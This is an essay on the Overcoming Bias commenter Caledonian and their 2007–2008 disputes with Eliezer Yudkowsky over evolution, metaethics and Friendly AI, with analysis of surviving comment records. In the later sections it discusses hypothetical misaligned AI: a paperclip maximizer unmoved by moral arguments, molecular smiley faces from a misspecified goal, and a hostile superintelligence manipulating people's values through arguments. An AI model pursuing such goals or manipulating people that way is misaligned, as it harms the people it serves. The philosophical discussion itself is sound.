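# Caledonian, the Overcoming Bias commenter who argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky

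## Overcoming Bias, its commenters and the surviving record

Caledonian was the pseudonym of a commenter on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human reasoning. In 2007 and 2008, Caledonian repeatedly argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the blog's two main authors, about evolution, rationality, morality and the design of artificial intelligence. The quarrel ended in deleted comments and a ban. Caledonian's surviving comments are scattered under other people's posts, among comments from many other readers.

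The comment thread under *The Meaning of Right*, a post Yudkowsky published in July 2008, gives a fair sample of the tone. One reader complained there that nobody else on the blog so consistently chose to read statements "as stupid rather than sensible". Caledonian replied that it was no matter of choice: "there have to be sensible interpretations available". The same reader mentioned that Caledonian kept a blog too, found them "articulate and intelligent" on it, and asked why they did not stick to that. Another compared Caledonian to Thersites, the common soldier in the *Iliad* who rails at King Agamemnon, with Yudkowsky as Agamemnon. (Thersites has a reasonable case against the king, and gets beaten for making it.)

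### The blog and Yudkowsky's posts

Overcoming Bias opened on November 20, 2006. A blog notice from that week, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), named five of the people behind it: the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Hal Finney, Peter McCluskey and Yudkowsky. The notice described the blog as part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The blog was about how to bring beliefs closer to reality despite habits such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. A few dozen people eventually wrote for it, according to its *About* page, but Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts.

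According to the list of early posts in LessWrong's old wiki entry *Overcoming Bias*, the blog's first weeks included Hanson on prediction markets, Finney on which kinds of thinker forecast well, Bostrom on what a bias is, and Yudkowsky, on November 22, comparing rationality to a martial art. When the blog reviewed its progress in January 2007, it had run 101 posts in 50 days and drawn 33,410 visits and 1,392 comments, about fourteen comments a post. One reader who replied to that review was most impressed by "the courteous quality of the debate".

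Yudkowsky's posts on the blog came to resemble a course of lectures. He had started the SL4 mailing list around 2001 and had often lost patience there with people who could not reason in ways he thought obvious. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he then turned to research on AI safety, made less progress than he wanted, and decided to teach the reasoning skills he believed such research needed. The resulting posts make up most of the Sequences, his linked series on reasoning, science, morality and AI.

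In *Misc Meta*, a housekeeping post from late 2007, Yudkowsky counted 40,965 words of posts for November alone, excluding his comments, and likened the work to running up a mountain through concrete. He was still averaging one post a day in September 2008. The archive list on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, shows thirty posts by him from that month, though six were collections of quotations.

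Each post built on earlier ones. In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky applied a distinction from an earlier post, between a word that names a relation (sexy *to someone*) and a word that names one fixed standard, to the word "right". He referred to at least two other earlier posts by title and left three further questions for separate posts. He also admitted that a post on morality between people should have come first, and published it about seventeen hours later. A commenter asked for a summary of all the "building block posts".

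Because Yudkowsky's later posts built on earlier ones, someone who rejected an early step had grounds for rejecting whatever depended on it, and could make the same objection under post after post. A reader who had accepted that step months before would see this as stubbornness, while the objector would think nobody had answered the objection yet.

The series was leading up to Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for a very capable AI designed so that its goals are good for humanity. Such a machine has no common sense or good nature until somebody supplies them, so its designer needs an account of "good" exact enough to build from.

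That need led him to metaethics, the study of what moral words mean and what, if anything, could make moral claims true, rather than of which acts are wrong. Yudkowsky thought most people could safely ignore the subject, but that he could not, since he had to make "a physical system outside myself do what's right". He published his own account in the summer of 2008, and Caledonian attacked it as it came out.

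### How commenting worked

Readers could comment on Overcoming Bias by typing a name and an email address into a form. The blog ran on TypePad, a commercial hosting service that also had a login system called TypeKey. In late 2007 a fault in TypeKey left some comments without names, and Yudkowsky advised people in *Misc Meta* to sign out and type their details by hand. Anyone who did so kept a pseudonym by typing the same name each time.

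While Yudkowsky was writing on Overcoming Bias, the site had no comment scores or karma (the running total of votes that many forums attach to a user), so readers could not vote a comment up the page or bury it. It also had no threads. Comments appeared in order of arrival, and a reply might sit twenty places below the comment it answered. People therefore often began by naming whoever they were answering, a habit that has turned out to matter a great deal for the archive.

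Readers noticed the drawbacks of long comment threads early. In the January 2007 discussion on Overcoming Bias, one observed that newcomers rarely enter a thread once it is long and noisy, and that back-and-forth between a few people is seldom desirable past a certain point. Another remarked that a comment in a two-week-old thread would reach hardly anyone except the people maintaining the site. Together, these observations make it fairly clear why a regular critic was a problem. Anyone who wanted their objections read had to comment while the post was new, and those objections and all their replies then sat in the one column that every other reader had to scroll through.

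The sidebar listed the blog's most recent comments, which made a frequent commenter even more conspicuous. Under the rules on the Overcoming Bias page as of August 2026, a commenter's name should appear no more than twice among the latest ten comments, though three times is tolerable on rare occasions and four never is. Post authors are exempt. Commenters should also be polite, stay on topic and keep comments under 500 words. They should use only one name, which makes the frequency rule enforceable.

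Those rules are undated, and the same page recounts events as late as 2013, so they may not have applied in exactly this form when Caledonian was active. The Recent Comments list certainly existed by then, since a reader of *Misc Meta* worried about technical questions clogging it up.

The people who ran the blog could delete comments. Under the same undated rules, "spam and trollers may be removed or banned". The July 2008 thread shows that Caledonian's comments could be deleted too, since one reader there supported deleting one of Caledonian's passages. Labels in capitals, including "MISREPRESENTATION", also surround parts of Caledonian's text in that thread. The labels are unsigned, but they look like the work of somebody with editing access.

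The lack of voting made deletion a more drastic step than it would be on a modern forum. Moderators could not rely on downvotes to make a poor comment less visible, so they had to leave it in full view, argue with it, or delete it.

### The move to LessWrong

Yudkowsky left Overcoming Bias in early 2009 to start LessWrong, a community site where readers could write posts as well as comment. According to LessWrong's own history, he seeded the site with his old posts in February, but the entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, dates the founding to early March. Both could be right if he copied the posts across before the site opened to the public. Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog, except for a period with co-authors that began in 2012.

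The comments moved to LessWrong with the posts and have changed software twice since Caledonian wrote them. LessWrong began on a system modeled on Reddit, with votes and nested replies. In 2017, according to *A Brief History of LessWrong*, a team led by Oliver Habryka took over the site and relaunched it on a new codebase.

The scores and comment counts now shown on the old posts are therefore poor evidence of how readers responded in 2008. GreaterWrong lists *The Meaning of Right* with 61 points and 156 comments. Overcoming Bias had no voting, so all of those points come from later readers. People on LessWrong also kept adding comments to the old threads for years, so today's count may include remarks by people who never saw the original blog. Likewise, a score on one of Caledonian's comments is not evidence of how its first readers took it.

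The flat order of the old Overcoming Bias comments also misleads readers who are used to threads. On one post, a LessWrong reader marveled that it had taken four years for anybody to object to a certain remark. Another explained that several people had objected at the time. Their replies were further down the page, with nothing visibly linking them to the remark.

Missing names are a worse problem. The TypeKey fault removed the names from some comments on the day they were posted. Many stored copies of the threads also omit every commenter's name, even where the original page displayed it. Style is a poor guide to who wrote a comment, because many people on the blog were blunt, and Caledonian was not the only one who doubted Yudkowsky's views on morality or AI. In the July 2008 thread, a commenter called Unknown argued that everyone had a moral duty to stop Yudkowsky from programming an AI.

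Deleted comments leave another kind of gap, because the replies to them usually remain. A reader may find an indignant reply and have only its author's account of what the deleted comment said. Counting the surviving comments would underestimate how many Caledonian wrote, and the missing ones are unlikely to be a random sample. The people running the blog had most reason to delete the rudest comments, so those that survive may make Caledonian seem milder than the full record would. A deleted comment may also have contained a sound objection alongside an insult.

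Sometimes a deleted passage survives because another person quoted it. In the thread under *The Meaning of Right*, a commenter tells someone called Lara that the portion she quotes from Caledonian deserved its deletion. A matching passage appears higher up, under the misspelled heading "Calhedonian", apparently in Lara's comment. The reply is good evidence that Caledonian wrote the words, but weaker evidence that the quotation is complete.

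Caledonian's retort about sensible interpretations, from the same thread, is easier to attribute, even in a copy without names. An earlier comment opens with "Caledonian:" and accuses that commenter of choosing to read statements as stupid. The retort repeats the accusation word for word, then answers it as the accused, denying that there was any choice. Someone else could have replied on Caledonian's behalf, but the wording would be odd, and nobody in the thread treats the comment that way.

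It is safe to credit Caledonian with a comment only if a copy prints the name beside it or another commenter identifies it as Caledonian's. Even then, some cases are unclear. Elsewhere in the thread, a sentence explaining to Caledonian what Yudkowsky had meant is followed immediately by "That point is utterly trivial." The most natural reading is that Caledonian quoted the explanation to dismiss it, and that the copy lost the indentation or quotation marks separating the two. The scorn is in character, and the comment is probably Caledonian's, but its attribution is less certain than that of the retort.

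## Objections on evolution, rationality and knowledge, 2007 to 2008

Caledonian can safely be credited with three comments under the posts on evolution that Yudkowsky published at the start of November 2007. All three concern how good a designer natural selection is compared with a person who can think. LessWrong shows two of them under the name "Caledonian2". The 2 probably comes from moving the comments between systems, since Robin Hanson's name appears as "Robin_Hanson2" in the same thread. A later reader quoted the third comment and attributed it to Caledonian.

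### Whether evolution is smarter than people

On November 2, in *An Alien God*, Yudkowsky considered why living things look designed. A rabbit's legs suit running and a fox's jaws suit tearing, but a single designer would hardly build foxes to catch rabbits and rabbits to escape foxes. Natural selection explains this conflict without a designer. Genes that happen to leave more copies become more common in each species, and nothing coordinates the two species. Natural selection also explains flaws such as the backward human retina.

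Caledonian's response was personal: "It really bothers you that a mindless, unthinking process is smarter than you". The jibe contains an argument, but it depends on what "smarter" means. Judged by finished products, natural selection easily beats people, and Yudkowsky conceded the next day that people could not build a self-replicating system the size of a butterfly. But selection does terribly when judged by improvement per attempt, because a failure provides no information except that one organism left fewer descendants.

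Another commenter, Recovering irrationalist, did not go as far as Caledonian but thought Yudkowsky was biased against anything involving randomness, and argued that designs relying on feedback, or on checks and balances, often survive unforeseen events that wreck designs without them. Yudkowsky replied that unforeseen events call for more thought and that noise does not help with them, because "a random key does not fit a random lock". Recovering irrationalist answered that a little feedback might still be worthwhile.

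### Random changes to a design

On November 3, in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky (2007) used two standard approximations from population genetics to estimate how slowly a useful gene spreads. Here *s* is the gene's advantage, so *s* = 0.03 means that carriers leave 3% more offspring on average, and *N* is the population size.

- Generations until every member has the gene = 2 ln(*N*) / *s*
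- Chance that a new mutation ever gets that far = 2*s*

For a 3% advantage in a population of 100,000, the first formula gives 2 × 11.51 / 0.03, or about 768 generations. The second gives 6%. A mutation that is plainly an improvement therefore has a 94% chance of dying out, usually because its first few carriers are unlucky, and on average it must arise about seventeen times before it takes hold once. With a 1% advantage the wait is about 2,300 generations and the chance of success is 2%. (Both formulas assume a small *s*. A reader who put in 1.03 instead of 0.03 got 22 generations and was understandably confused.)

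Yudkowsky then warned human planners against the method. He thought anybody who made random changes to a strategy and waited 768 rounds of testing to adopt a 3% improvement would do as badly as they deserved to. Caledonian disagreed, arguing that random changes "might well be worth trying" if a firm's engineers are struggling to find even a 1% improvement and a small improvement is valuable enough. Caledonian also thought that as a system became more complex and harder for people to understand, the method became more likely to find gains that analysis could not. The comment ended, "Rationality is unspeakably powerful, but it's not everything."

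The first half of this is right, as an invented example shows. Suppose one random change in 2,000 cuts a factory's costs by 1%, and that 1% is worth $1 million a year. If a computer simulation can test each change for $5, the firm should expect to spend about $10,000 per improvement, far less than the improvement saves in a year. If every test means building a $20,000 prototype, the same improvement costs about $40 million. Another commenter, Doug S., had already pointed out in the thread that the method can pay when each round of testing is cheap enough.

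The 768 generations are also less of a problem for an engineer than they seem. They measure how long a gene takes to spread by breeding once it exists. Yudkowsky explained this delay well in the same post by imagining a Henry Ford who has to sell each car to buy parts for 1.01 more, and who can find no investors or imitators. An engineer can put a random change into every machine the morning after it tests well, and doesn't have to lose 94% of the good ones to bad luck. The engineer still has to try all the changes that fail, but doesn't have to wait for the successful ones to spread.

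Caledonian's claim about complexity is weaker, and Yudkowsky's lock is a good test of it. A silent combination lock with twenty digits has 10^20 settings, and a machine trying a million a second would need about three million years to try them all. If the lock instead clicks whenever a digit is right, the same machine can find the digits one at a time, with at most ten tries for each, and open the lock within 200 tries. The person turning the dials need not understand either lock. Trial and error works on the second lock because partial success is detectable, and not understanding the silent lock doesn't make it easier to open.

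Some complex systems are hard for engineers to understand because thousands of small effects add up, and random changes can work well in them. In others, a change helps only in combination with several more, each useless or harmful alone. A system may also be a mixture of the two. Caledonian did not separate these cases, and the claim that random search has the advantage in incomprehensible systems holds only for the first kind.

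Yudkowsky's reply, addressed to "Everyone", focused on the second case. Doug S. and another commenter, Cyan, had brought up genetic algorithms, computer programs that keep a pool of candidate designs, alter them at random and breed from the best. Yudkowsky thought these did a respectable job of bending a single shape to satisfy many criteria, or of finding a fast algorithm a few dozen lines long. He wrote that with anything bigger they ran into an "exponential explosion" of possibilities, the problem of the silent lock. He told readers to consult AI textbooks on the subject instead of business books that praised chaos.

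Later comments in the thread support the warning, but not as a universal rule. Luke A. Somers remembered a fellow student who used a genetic algorithm to configure a programmable chip. It took half a semester to get seven bits from seven inputs to seven outputs in the right order. Houshalter answered that such programs assume good solutions lie near other good solutions, so their success depends on the problem and how the programmer represents it. Houshalter's rule is better than Yudkowsky's or Caledonian's because it identifies what determines whether the method works.

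Biologists have found that the difficulty also applies to natural selection. *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019) deals with epistasis, where the effect of one gene depends on which others are present. Every possible genome can be pictured as a place on a map, with height standing for fitness. Biologists had usually assumed that a population climbs to the nearest peak fairly quickly. The paper shows that on some maps the climb takes too many steps to be feasible, even where no two mutations are each harmful alone but helpful together.

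This only partly supports Yudkowsky. A population that has not reached a local peak still has, by definition, at least one step upward available. Caledonian had promised "bonuses", not the best possible design, and a population can keep gaining those for a very long time without ever reaching a peak.

Frances Arnold's work on enzymes is a good practical example in Caledonian's favor. In the early 1990s Arnold, an American chemical engineer, began improving enzymes by introducing random mutations, testing the results, keeping the best and repeating the process. Chemists could seldom predict which changes to an enzyme would help, but they could test many cheaply. Arnold shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. A person still had to choose the goal, build the test and decide how many mutations to allow, so the method did not replace thought with blind variation.

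Cyan had put the matter more carefully than either of the main disputants, arguing that reasoning beats evolution when it has enough knowledge to work on, but that an evolutionary search may be the best option when that knowledge is missing and hard to get. Caledonian's last line is ambiguous about what "rationality" means. Rationality is certainly not everything if it means working out a design from an understanding of its parts. But it can also mean choosing whatever method is likely to succeed, and in that sense an engineer who compares costs and decides to test random changes is rational.

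The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, whom Yudkowsky admired, held a position similar to Caledonian's. Recovering irrationalist, after praising the post, quoted a passage in which they argued that random modifications are not limited to what an engineer is clever enough to think of, so evolution can arrive at solutions only an omniscient engineer could have planned. Yudkowsky answered "Yes", then said that the pair had been wrong in a different dispute, about whether human biases are useful adaptations or the result of limited computing power. That may be so, but it does not refute the quoted argument.

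### The long wait for animals

In his reply on genetic algorithms, Yudkowsky reminded readers that evolution ran for billions of years before the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms a little over 500 million years ago. He added that genetic algorithms had not yet reached multicellular life or sex. Caledonian quoted the sentence about the Cambrian and objected that it would be a powerful argument only if evolution had a "telos", a built-in goal, that included complex animals. Evolution has no such goal. Caledonian thought rock-eating single cells were probably far better equipped than people to survive in this universe. The comment ended with another jibe, that evolution "seems to have you outnumbered."

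Caledonian was right about the biology. Natural selection favors whatever leaves more descendants in current conditions, and for most of the history of life that meant microbes. Some of them do live on minerals deep in the Earth's crust, where no large animal could survive. But the comment did not correct Yudkowsky's view of evolution, because he had made the same point about purpose at length the day before in *An Alien God*.

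It works better as an objection to his inference. He was using the long wait as evidence that mutation and selection are slow at producing complicated things. That evidence still has some value, because a process can be slow at something without aiming at it, as a river may take millions of years to cut a canyon. But the lack of a goal makes the evidence harder to interpret. The wait shows how long complex animals took to appear when nothing was selecting for complex animals as such, whereas somebody running a genetic algorithm selects for the desired result from the first round.

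Dogs show how much faster selective breeding can be than natural selection. Wolves lived for hundreds of thousands of years without producing a dachshund, but German breeders produced one from their hunting dogs within a few centuries. The wolves' history would have been a badly misleading guide to what selective breeding could do. For the same reason, the Cambrian example supports Yudkowsky's low opinion of genetic algorithms much less than his argument about exponential explosion does. Caledonian challenged the example but did not address that argument.

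Yudkowsky did not respond to the objection. He wrote three more comments in the thread, one answering Hanson's question about when a gene counts as universal and two answering Recovering irrationalist.

### A limit on what selection can build

Yudkowsky's post of November 4, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, addressed the claim behind Caledonian's first jibe, though he did not frame it as an answer to anyone. He asked whether the cumulative power of natural selection, after 3.85 billion years, must be beyond human intelligence. He answered "Not necessarily" and tried to calculate an upper limit.

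If two parents have four children and two survive to breed, selection has removed half the possibilities, which in information theory is one bit. Yudkowsky took one bit per generation as roughly the most that a mammal's whole gene pool can gain. Selection must also keep removing harmful copying errors, which arise at about one per hundred million DNA letters per generation. He assumed that removing each harmful mutation takes one death. On that assumption, selection can protect only about a hundred million letters. A letter carries two bits and a byte is eight, so the meaningful part of the human genome would fit into 25 megabytes, compared with 750 for all three billion letters.

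Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check the result, and its output did not match his argument. Wei Dai, another participant, rewrote the program and reported that the amount of information selection could maintain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Halving the mutation rate would then quadruple the amount, whereas Yudkowsky's argument implied it would only double. One weak point in the argument is the rule of one death per mutation. Sexual reproduction shuffles genes, so some offspring get far more than their share of harmful mutations, and a single death can remove several at once.

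Yudkowsky added a notice to the post saying that his mathematics "should be regarded as having failed" and that readers should cite the older biological arguments instead. The later wiki summary he wrote with others, *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, still calls some limit of this kind probable.

The failure removed one argument against Caledonian's claim that evolution was the smarter of the two, but did little to establish the claim. A larger limit on the genome would mean that selection can preserve more, but it would not imply that selection finds improvements faster, and it does not change the figure of 768 generations. Stored copies of this thread omit the commenters' names, so its many objections cannot safely be attributed to Caledonian.

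### The same objection twice

In both threads, Caledonian objected to Yudkowsky's standard of comparison. The objection to the November 2 post was that Yudkowsky looked down on a process whose products outclassed his own. The objection to the November 3 post was that he judged evolution by how soon it produced animals, when producing them was not its goal. These objections are hard to reconcile, because if evolution has no goal, it cannot be better than Yudkowsky at reaching one. Calling it "smarter" is then as loose as calling it "stupid", as his title does.

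Each of the two November 3 comments quotes a single sentence from Yudkowsky and adds a condition he had left out: the value of a small improvement in one case, and the lack of a goal in the other. Both conditions matter, but neither comment addresses the post's main subject, the calculation of how genes spread. A reader who had followed that calculation could reasonably feel that Caledonian was raising side issues.

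## Objections on morality and Friendly AI, 2008

In the summer of 2008 Yudkowsky turned from evolution to morality, and Caledonian's objections began to bear more directly on his main arguments. Their most important exchange was in the comments on *The Meaning of Right*, where Caledonian attacked Yudkowsky's claim that no moral argument could persuade every possible mind.

### One fixed standard

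Yudkowsky began with a train bearing down on a child on the tracks. If it is right to flip the switch that stops the train, it is also right to pull a string that flips the switch, and to press a button that pulls the string. Rightness spreads backward from an outcome to its causes. But this does not explain why the child's survival is good. Someone might answer that the child could become a great scientist, but that only raises the question of why that is good.

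To show where such a chain could stop, he imagined a simple machine built to save a child. It searches backward from situations in which the child lives, marking every step that leads there, and forward from the actions it can take. When the two searches meet, it has a plan. For this machine, "should" means only "leads to the child living."

Yudkowsky thought a person's "should" worked in a similar way but stood for an enormous computation. The computation covered whether everyone survived, how many people were happy, whether they controlled their own lives, whether the outcome was fair, and much else that nobody could write down. It also included the arguments that would change the person's mind if they heard them.

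A property can be a fact even if somebody has to compute it. If you sort seventeen apples into groups of five, two are left over. The apples have no label with a 2 on it, but anyone who says the remainder is 3 is wrong. Yudkowsky thought moral judgments could be true or false in the same way.

This works only if the computation stays fixed. Whether somebody wants an act depends on both the person and the act, so we can write it as W(person, act). Rightness, on Yudkowsky's account, depends only on the act, so it is R(act). Suppose someone slips you a pill that makes you want to kill people. W(you, murder) changes from no to yes, but R(murder) is still no, because R doesn't depend on what you currently want. You might kill somebody, but you would no longer be acting on morality.

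Because R includes the arguments that would persuade you, Yudkowsky needs a way to distinguish arguments that correct your view of what is right from influences that merely change it. This is easy for the pill, which is clearly not an argument, but harder for brilliant rhetoric, which could do either.

### Minds that moral arguments do not move

Caledonian attacked a passage that Yudkowsky had added to the post after early commenters asked how the standard could apply to people who did not share it. In it, Yudkowsky was hopeful about humans. He argued that if three people find a pie, the idea of taking a third each will occur to all of them, and that a psychopath's demand for the whole pie does not make it fair to give it to him. But he had no such hope for a paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might fully understand that pressing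 the button would save the child, but it would press the button only if that led to more paperclips.

Yudkowsky had argued more generally in an earlier essay, *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, that no argument would persuade every possible mind. If a physical system accepts an argument, an engineer can modify the system to reject it. He thought people believed in universally compelling arguments because they imagined that every mind contains a core of reasonableness, separate from its machinery, that would recognize a good argument. But a computer runs its program without first deciding whether to follow it.

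Larry D'Anna, another commenter, told Caledonian under *The Meaning of Right* that for any supposedly universal argument, he could "cook up" a mind that it would not convince. A designer could take a mind that accepts argument A and add a rule to reject A whenever it comes up. The altered mind can agree with the original about everything else. If somebody then produces argument B, the designer can build another mind with a rule against B. An argument isn't universal if even one mind rejects it, so no single mind has to resist every argument.

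### Caledonian's charge of triviality

Caledonian at first misunderstood Yudkowsky's claim, replying that mathematicians routinely prove things about infinitely large sets, so the size of the space of possible minds was no obstacle to universal arguments about it. Another reader explained that Yudkowsky meant arguments that had to convince the minds themselves, not proofs about them.

The next response was much better. Caledonian called the point "utterly trivial", because a designer can give a mind any relationship between input and output. One could even build a mind that reasons well in general and fails only when a particular person makes a particular argument. In Caledonian's view, this gave nobody a reason to stop searching for valid moral arguments, or to demand arguments that would convince everything capable of being convinced. (This unsigned comment is probably Caledonian's, since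 two readers then answered Caledonian by name on exactly this point.)

Caledonian later added that if arguments had to meet such a standard, "we'd have to discard all arguments about anything". He was right, as an example from arithmetic shows. Euclid proved that there is no largest prime number. If someone takes a program that can follow his proof and adds a rule to reject it, the proof no longer convinces every possible mind, but nobody would conclude that there might be a largest prime or that prime numbers are a matter of taste. A commenter called Allan similarly argued that for any objective fact, there are presumably possible minds that nobody could convince of it. The construction therefore cannot show that morality is any less objective than arithmetic.

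Caledonian was wrong to suggest that Yudkowsky saw no point in looking for convincing arguments, as both of the readers who replied by name said. Yudkowsky compared the objectivity of moral judgments to that of mathematics, and he told readers to carry on with the same moral arguments as before. "You will just have to argue it out," he wrote. His point was that morality could be real without persuading a paperclip maximizer. Caledonian agreed that it was absurd to require an argument to persuade every possible mind.

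The claim was still worth making because some people, including Yudkowsky himself, had believed the opposite. In *Could Anything Be Right?*, another of his posts from July 2008, he recalled thinking in 1999 that a superintelligence with no moral starting point was bound to work out what was right because it was so intelligent. If that were true, nobody would need to work on Friendly AI separately, since they could build the most intelligent machine possible and let it discover morality. A single intelligent mind unmoved by moral arguments is enough to show that this plan is not guaranteed to work.

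The construction that Caledonian called trivial, a mind with a special rule against one argument, does not show that the plan is likely to fail, because nobody would build such a mind by accident. The paperclip maximizer is a much more worrying example because it needs no such rule. It also shows a difference between morality and arithmetic. If the maximizer believes that 2 + 2 = 5, it will order the wrong amount of wire and make fewer paperclips, so its goal gives it a reason to get arithmetic right. Ignoring a moral argument does not interfere with that goal. Yudkowsky's theory therefore depends much more on the paperclip maximizer than on the mind with the special rule.

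Caledonian could have answered by denying that a paperclip maximizer is rational. They had written that people need only consider rational arguments that convince rational minds, and one reader asked how Caledonian defined a rational mind. If it means a mind with accurate beliefs that chooses effective ways to reach its goals, the paperclip maximizer seems to qualify. Requiring good goals as well would exclude it, but only because the definition would then already include some morality.

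A more ambitious option is Immanuel Kant's view that reason alone commits every rational being to the moral law. If he was right, the paperclip maximizer must be making a mistake in its reasoning. Describing the machine does not prove Kant wrong, but his defenders still have to identify the mistake. No comment in this thread that can safely be credited to Caledonian tries to do so. Roko, a commenter who believed in a single canonical system of values, said only that some minds "are simply not rational". Like Caledonian, Roko also complained that Yudkowsky's claim, though "trivially true", missed the point.

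### Whether people share the standard

Other commenters were more concerned with moral disagreement between people than with hypothetical machines. Andy Wood agreed with Yudkowsky about the value of happiness and human life, but asked how people who defined "right" differently were wrong, except in disagreeing with him. Another commenter described a rival computation that added up submission, worship and the conquest of heathens. On this view, Yudkowsky had replaced the question of which acts are right with the equally hard question of which computation to use.

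Allan asked why anyone should choose Morality_8472 over Morality_11283. Yudkowsky replied, "You just used the word 'should'," and asked what that word could mean unless Allan already had some morality to choose with. This is a good answer to anyone looking for a neutral position from which to compare moralities, but it doesn't settle a dispute between two people who start from different ones.

A later reader imagined such a pair, Bob and Sally. Bob thinks the right act is whichever satisfies the most preferences, while Sally follows only rules that a rational agent could will everyone to follow. In the example, both learn all the relevant facts and reason perfectly, but they still disagree. The pill example applies to each of them, because a pill would not change Bob's standard or Sally's. But they mean different things by "right", and Yudkowsky's theory provides no further standard to decide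 between them.

He thought such cases were probably rare. He believed human brains were so similar that people's standards would largely overlap, and he doubted that any current moral disagreement was really impossible to resolve. One commenter asked whether people are built to agree after enough discussion, or only to expect that they will. Nobody can run the experiment, which, as Yudkowsky described it, would involve giving people all the facts and a million years to think.

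Small moral differences may not matter much for Friendly AI. One commenter pointed out that even if Yudkowsky's morality differed from their own by 1%, an AI that followed it would be far better than a paperclip maximizer. The commenter Unknown, who had argued that everybody had a duty to stop Yudkowsky, had second thoughts during the discussion. Unknown now reasoned that people's standards might differ in detail but could still give the same answer if they all favored compromise.

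Caledonian made a related complaint in another thread. They accused Yudkowsky of "building castles in the clouds" and getting the roof to support the foundation, and asked why anyone should care about a moral code he had "arbitrarily chosen to call right". A reader who quoted both remarks replied to Caledonian, agreeing that Yudkowsky's code had no solid foundation but saying they thought no other code had one either. The reader added that Caledonian should care about Caledonian's own code, which would overlap with Yudkowsky's because both were human.

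The reader accepted that this was moral relativism. Yudkowsky disagreed and called his theory "real and objective, just not universal". His standard does not change when somebody's opinion does, so it avoids the crudest kind of relativism. But Caledonian had asked why this standard should be called "right", and Yudkowsky's answer still relies on a person's existing values.

Another reply to the castle complaint started from the fact that a castle's roof rests on the walls, the walls on the floor, the floor on the foundation, the foundation on bedrock and the bedrock on the planet. Asking what holds up the planet makes no sense, because "up" has no meaning at that point. The analogy shows that a chain of support can end without anything missing, but not that moral justification ends this way, which is what Caledonian doubted.

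Caledonian's own alternative is harder to identify. A commenter on *Could Anything Be Right?* asked how Caledonian would recognize objective morals, how anyone else could then do so, and whether Caledonian could give an example. The next commenter contrasted solitary tigers with wolves that live by the rules of a pack, and asked what system could count both ways of life as correct. This reads like an answer, but the copy of the comments omits the author's name. Even if Caledonian wrote it, explaining why an animal behaves as it does does not show that it ought to.

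### The order of the arguments

Several commenters connected Yudkowsky's theory with coherent extrapolated volition, his 2004 proposal that an AI act on the wishes people would share if they knew more and had thought further. He confirmed that the latest version of the plan covered the whole human species, not just the programmers. One reader asked whether extrapolation would really make a father oppose cutting his daughter's genitals, or a thief decide not to keep a stolen iPod. Yudkowsky suggested imagining that the father knew the different lives his daughter might lead as fully as if he had lived them himself, and that the thief had read everything in the Library of Congress.

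A commenter called TGGP did not see why such an improved self should have any authority, writing, "He's not in charge, I am." If hearing every argument would make TGGP devote a lifetime to cleaning outhouses, TGGP would reject the judgment of the version that had heard them.

Marcello, another commenter, raised a more serious problem. Yudkowsky used "godshatter" for the many separate desires that evolution left in people, and Marcello objected that these are not like the axioms of arithmetic. The order in which someone hears arguments, their mood, or a cup of coffee could affect which arguments they come to trust. They may judge the case for equality by the case for liberty, or the reverse, depending on which they hear first. Ten arguments can be heard in 3,628,800 orders. If those orders lead to different conclusions, there is no single answer to what a person would think after hearing them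 all.

Wei Dai pressed the point after the thread had moved to LessWrong. Yudkowsky answered that a Friendly AI should act only where people's extrapolated wishes are coherent. Wei Dai asked why he expected any coherence. A hostile superintelligence might find an argument that converted someone to a new morality and persuaded them to ignore every later argument. When somebody suggested that most people would at least not want to be turned into paperclips, Wei Dai replied that they had not yet heard the argument that would make them want it. Even if hearing the arguments in most orders led to the same conclusion, that might be an accident of how human brains respond to arguments they never evolved to handle, and the conclusion might be horrifying.

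This objection is stronger than Caledonian's. The pill example works because "right" refers to one fixed computation. But if that computation includes every argument that would persuade a person, and the result depends on the order of the arguments, then Yudkowsky has not specified a single computation. He could choose an order, but he would need a reason to prefer it, and that reason would itself be a moral judgment. His post partly allowed for this by saying that the extrapolation applied "to whatever extent" it was coherent.

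About a decade later, another commenter offered a more modest defense. The commenter imagined emulating a thousand copies of Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who live together comfortably and discuss what an AI should do until a large majority agrees on a plan. Slightly different versions of this procedure might produce very different plans, but the commenter would still be fairly happy with one chosen at random, because many plans could be acceptable even though making paperclips is not. This is a reasonable position for someone designing an AI, but it means giving up the idea that extrapolation will reveal one correct answer, and relying on our present values to judge which answers are acceptable.

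### Defining "good" for a machine

In a passage that somebody had marked for deletion, Caledonian also complained that *The Meaning of Right* contained no operational definitions, meaning definitions that let someone check whether something qualifies. Such definitions matter to anyone who hopes to build its standard of rightness into a machine. Yudkowsky had admitted that nobody could write that standard down, but he did not think a simpler definition would solve the problem.

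Yudkowsky explained why in August, in *Magical Categories*. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed in 2001 that simple machines learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language. Designers could then build what those machines learned into more intelligent machines as basic values. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied indignantly that any superintelligence could surely tell a smiley face from a person.

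Yudkowsky agreed that the AI could tell human smiles from molecular smiley faces, but that would not make it classify them as Hibbard wanted. Suppose its training examples include three smiles, along with frowns, cats, a boat and a car. A rule that accepts only human smiles fits these examples, and so does a rule that also accepts molecular smiley faces. The examples include no molecular smiley faces, so they give the AI no basis for choosing between the rules. People reject the second rule immediately, but they draw on everything else they value to do so.

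He illustrated the danger with a story whose source he had never been able to trace. Army researchers trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks, using fifty photographs with tanks and fifty without. It then classified another hundred photographs perfectly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

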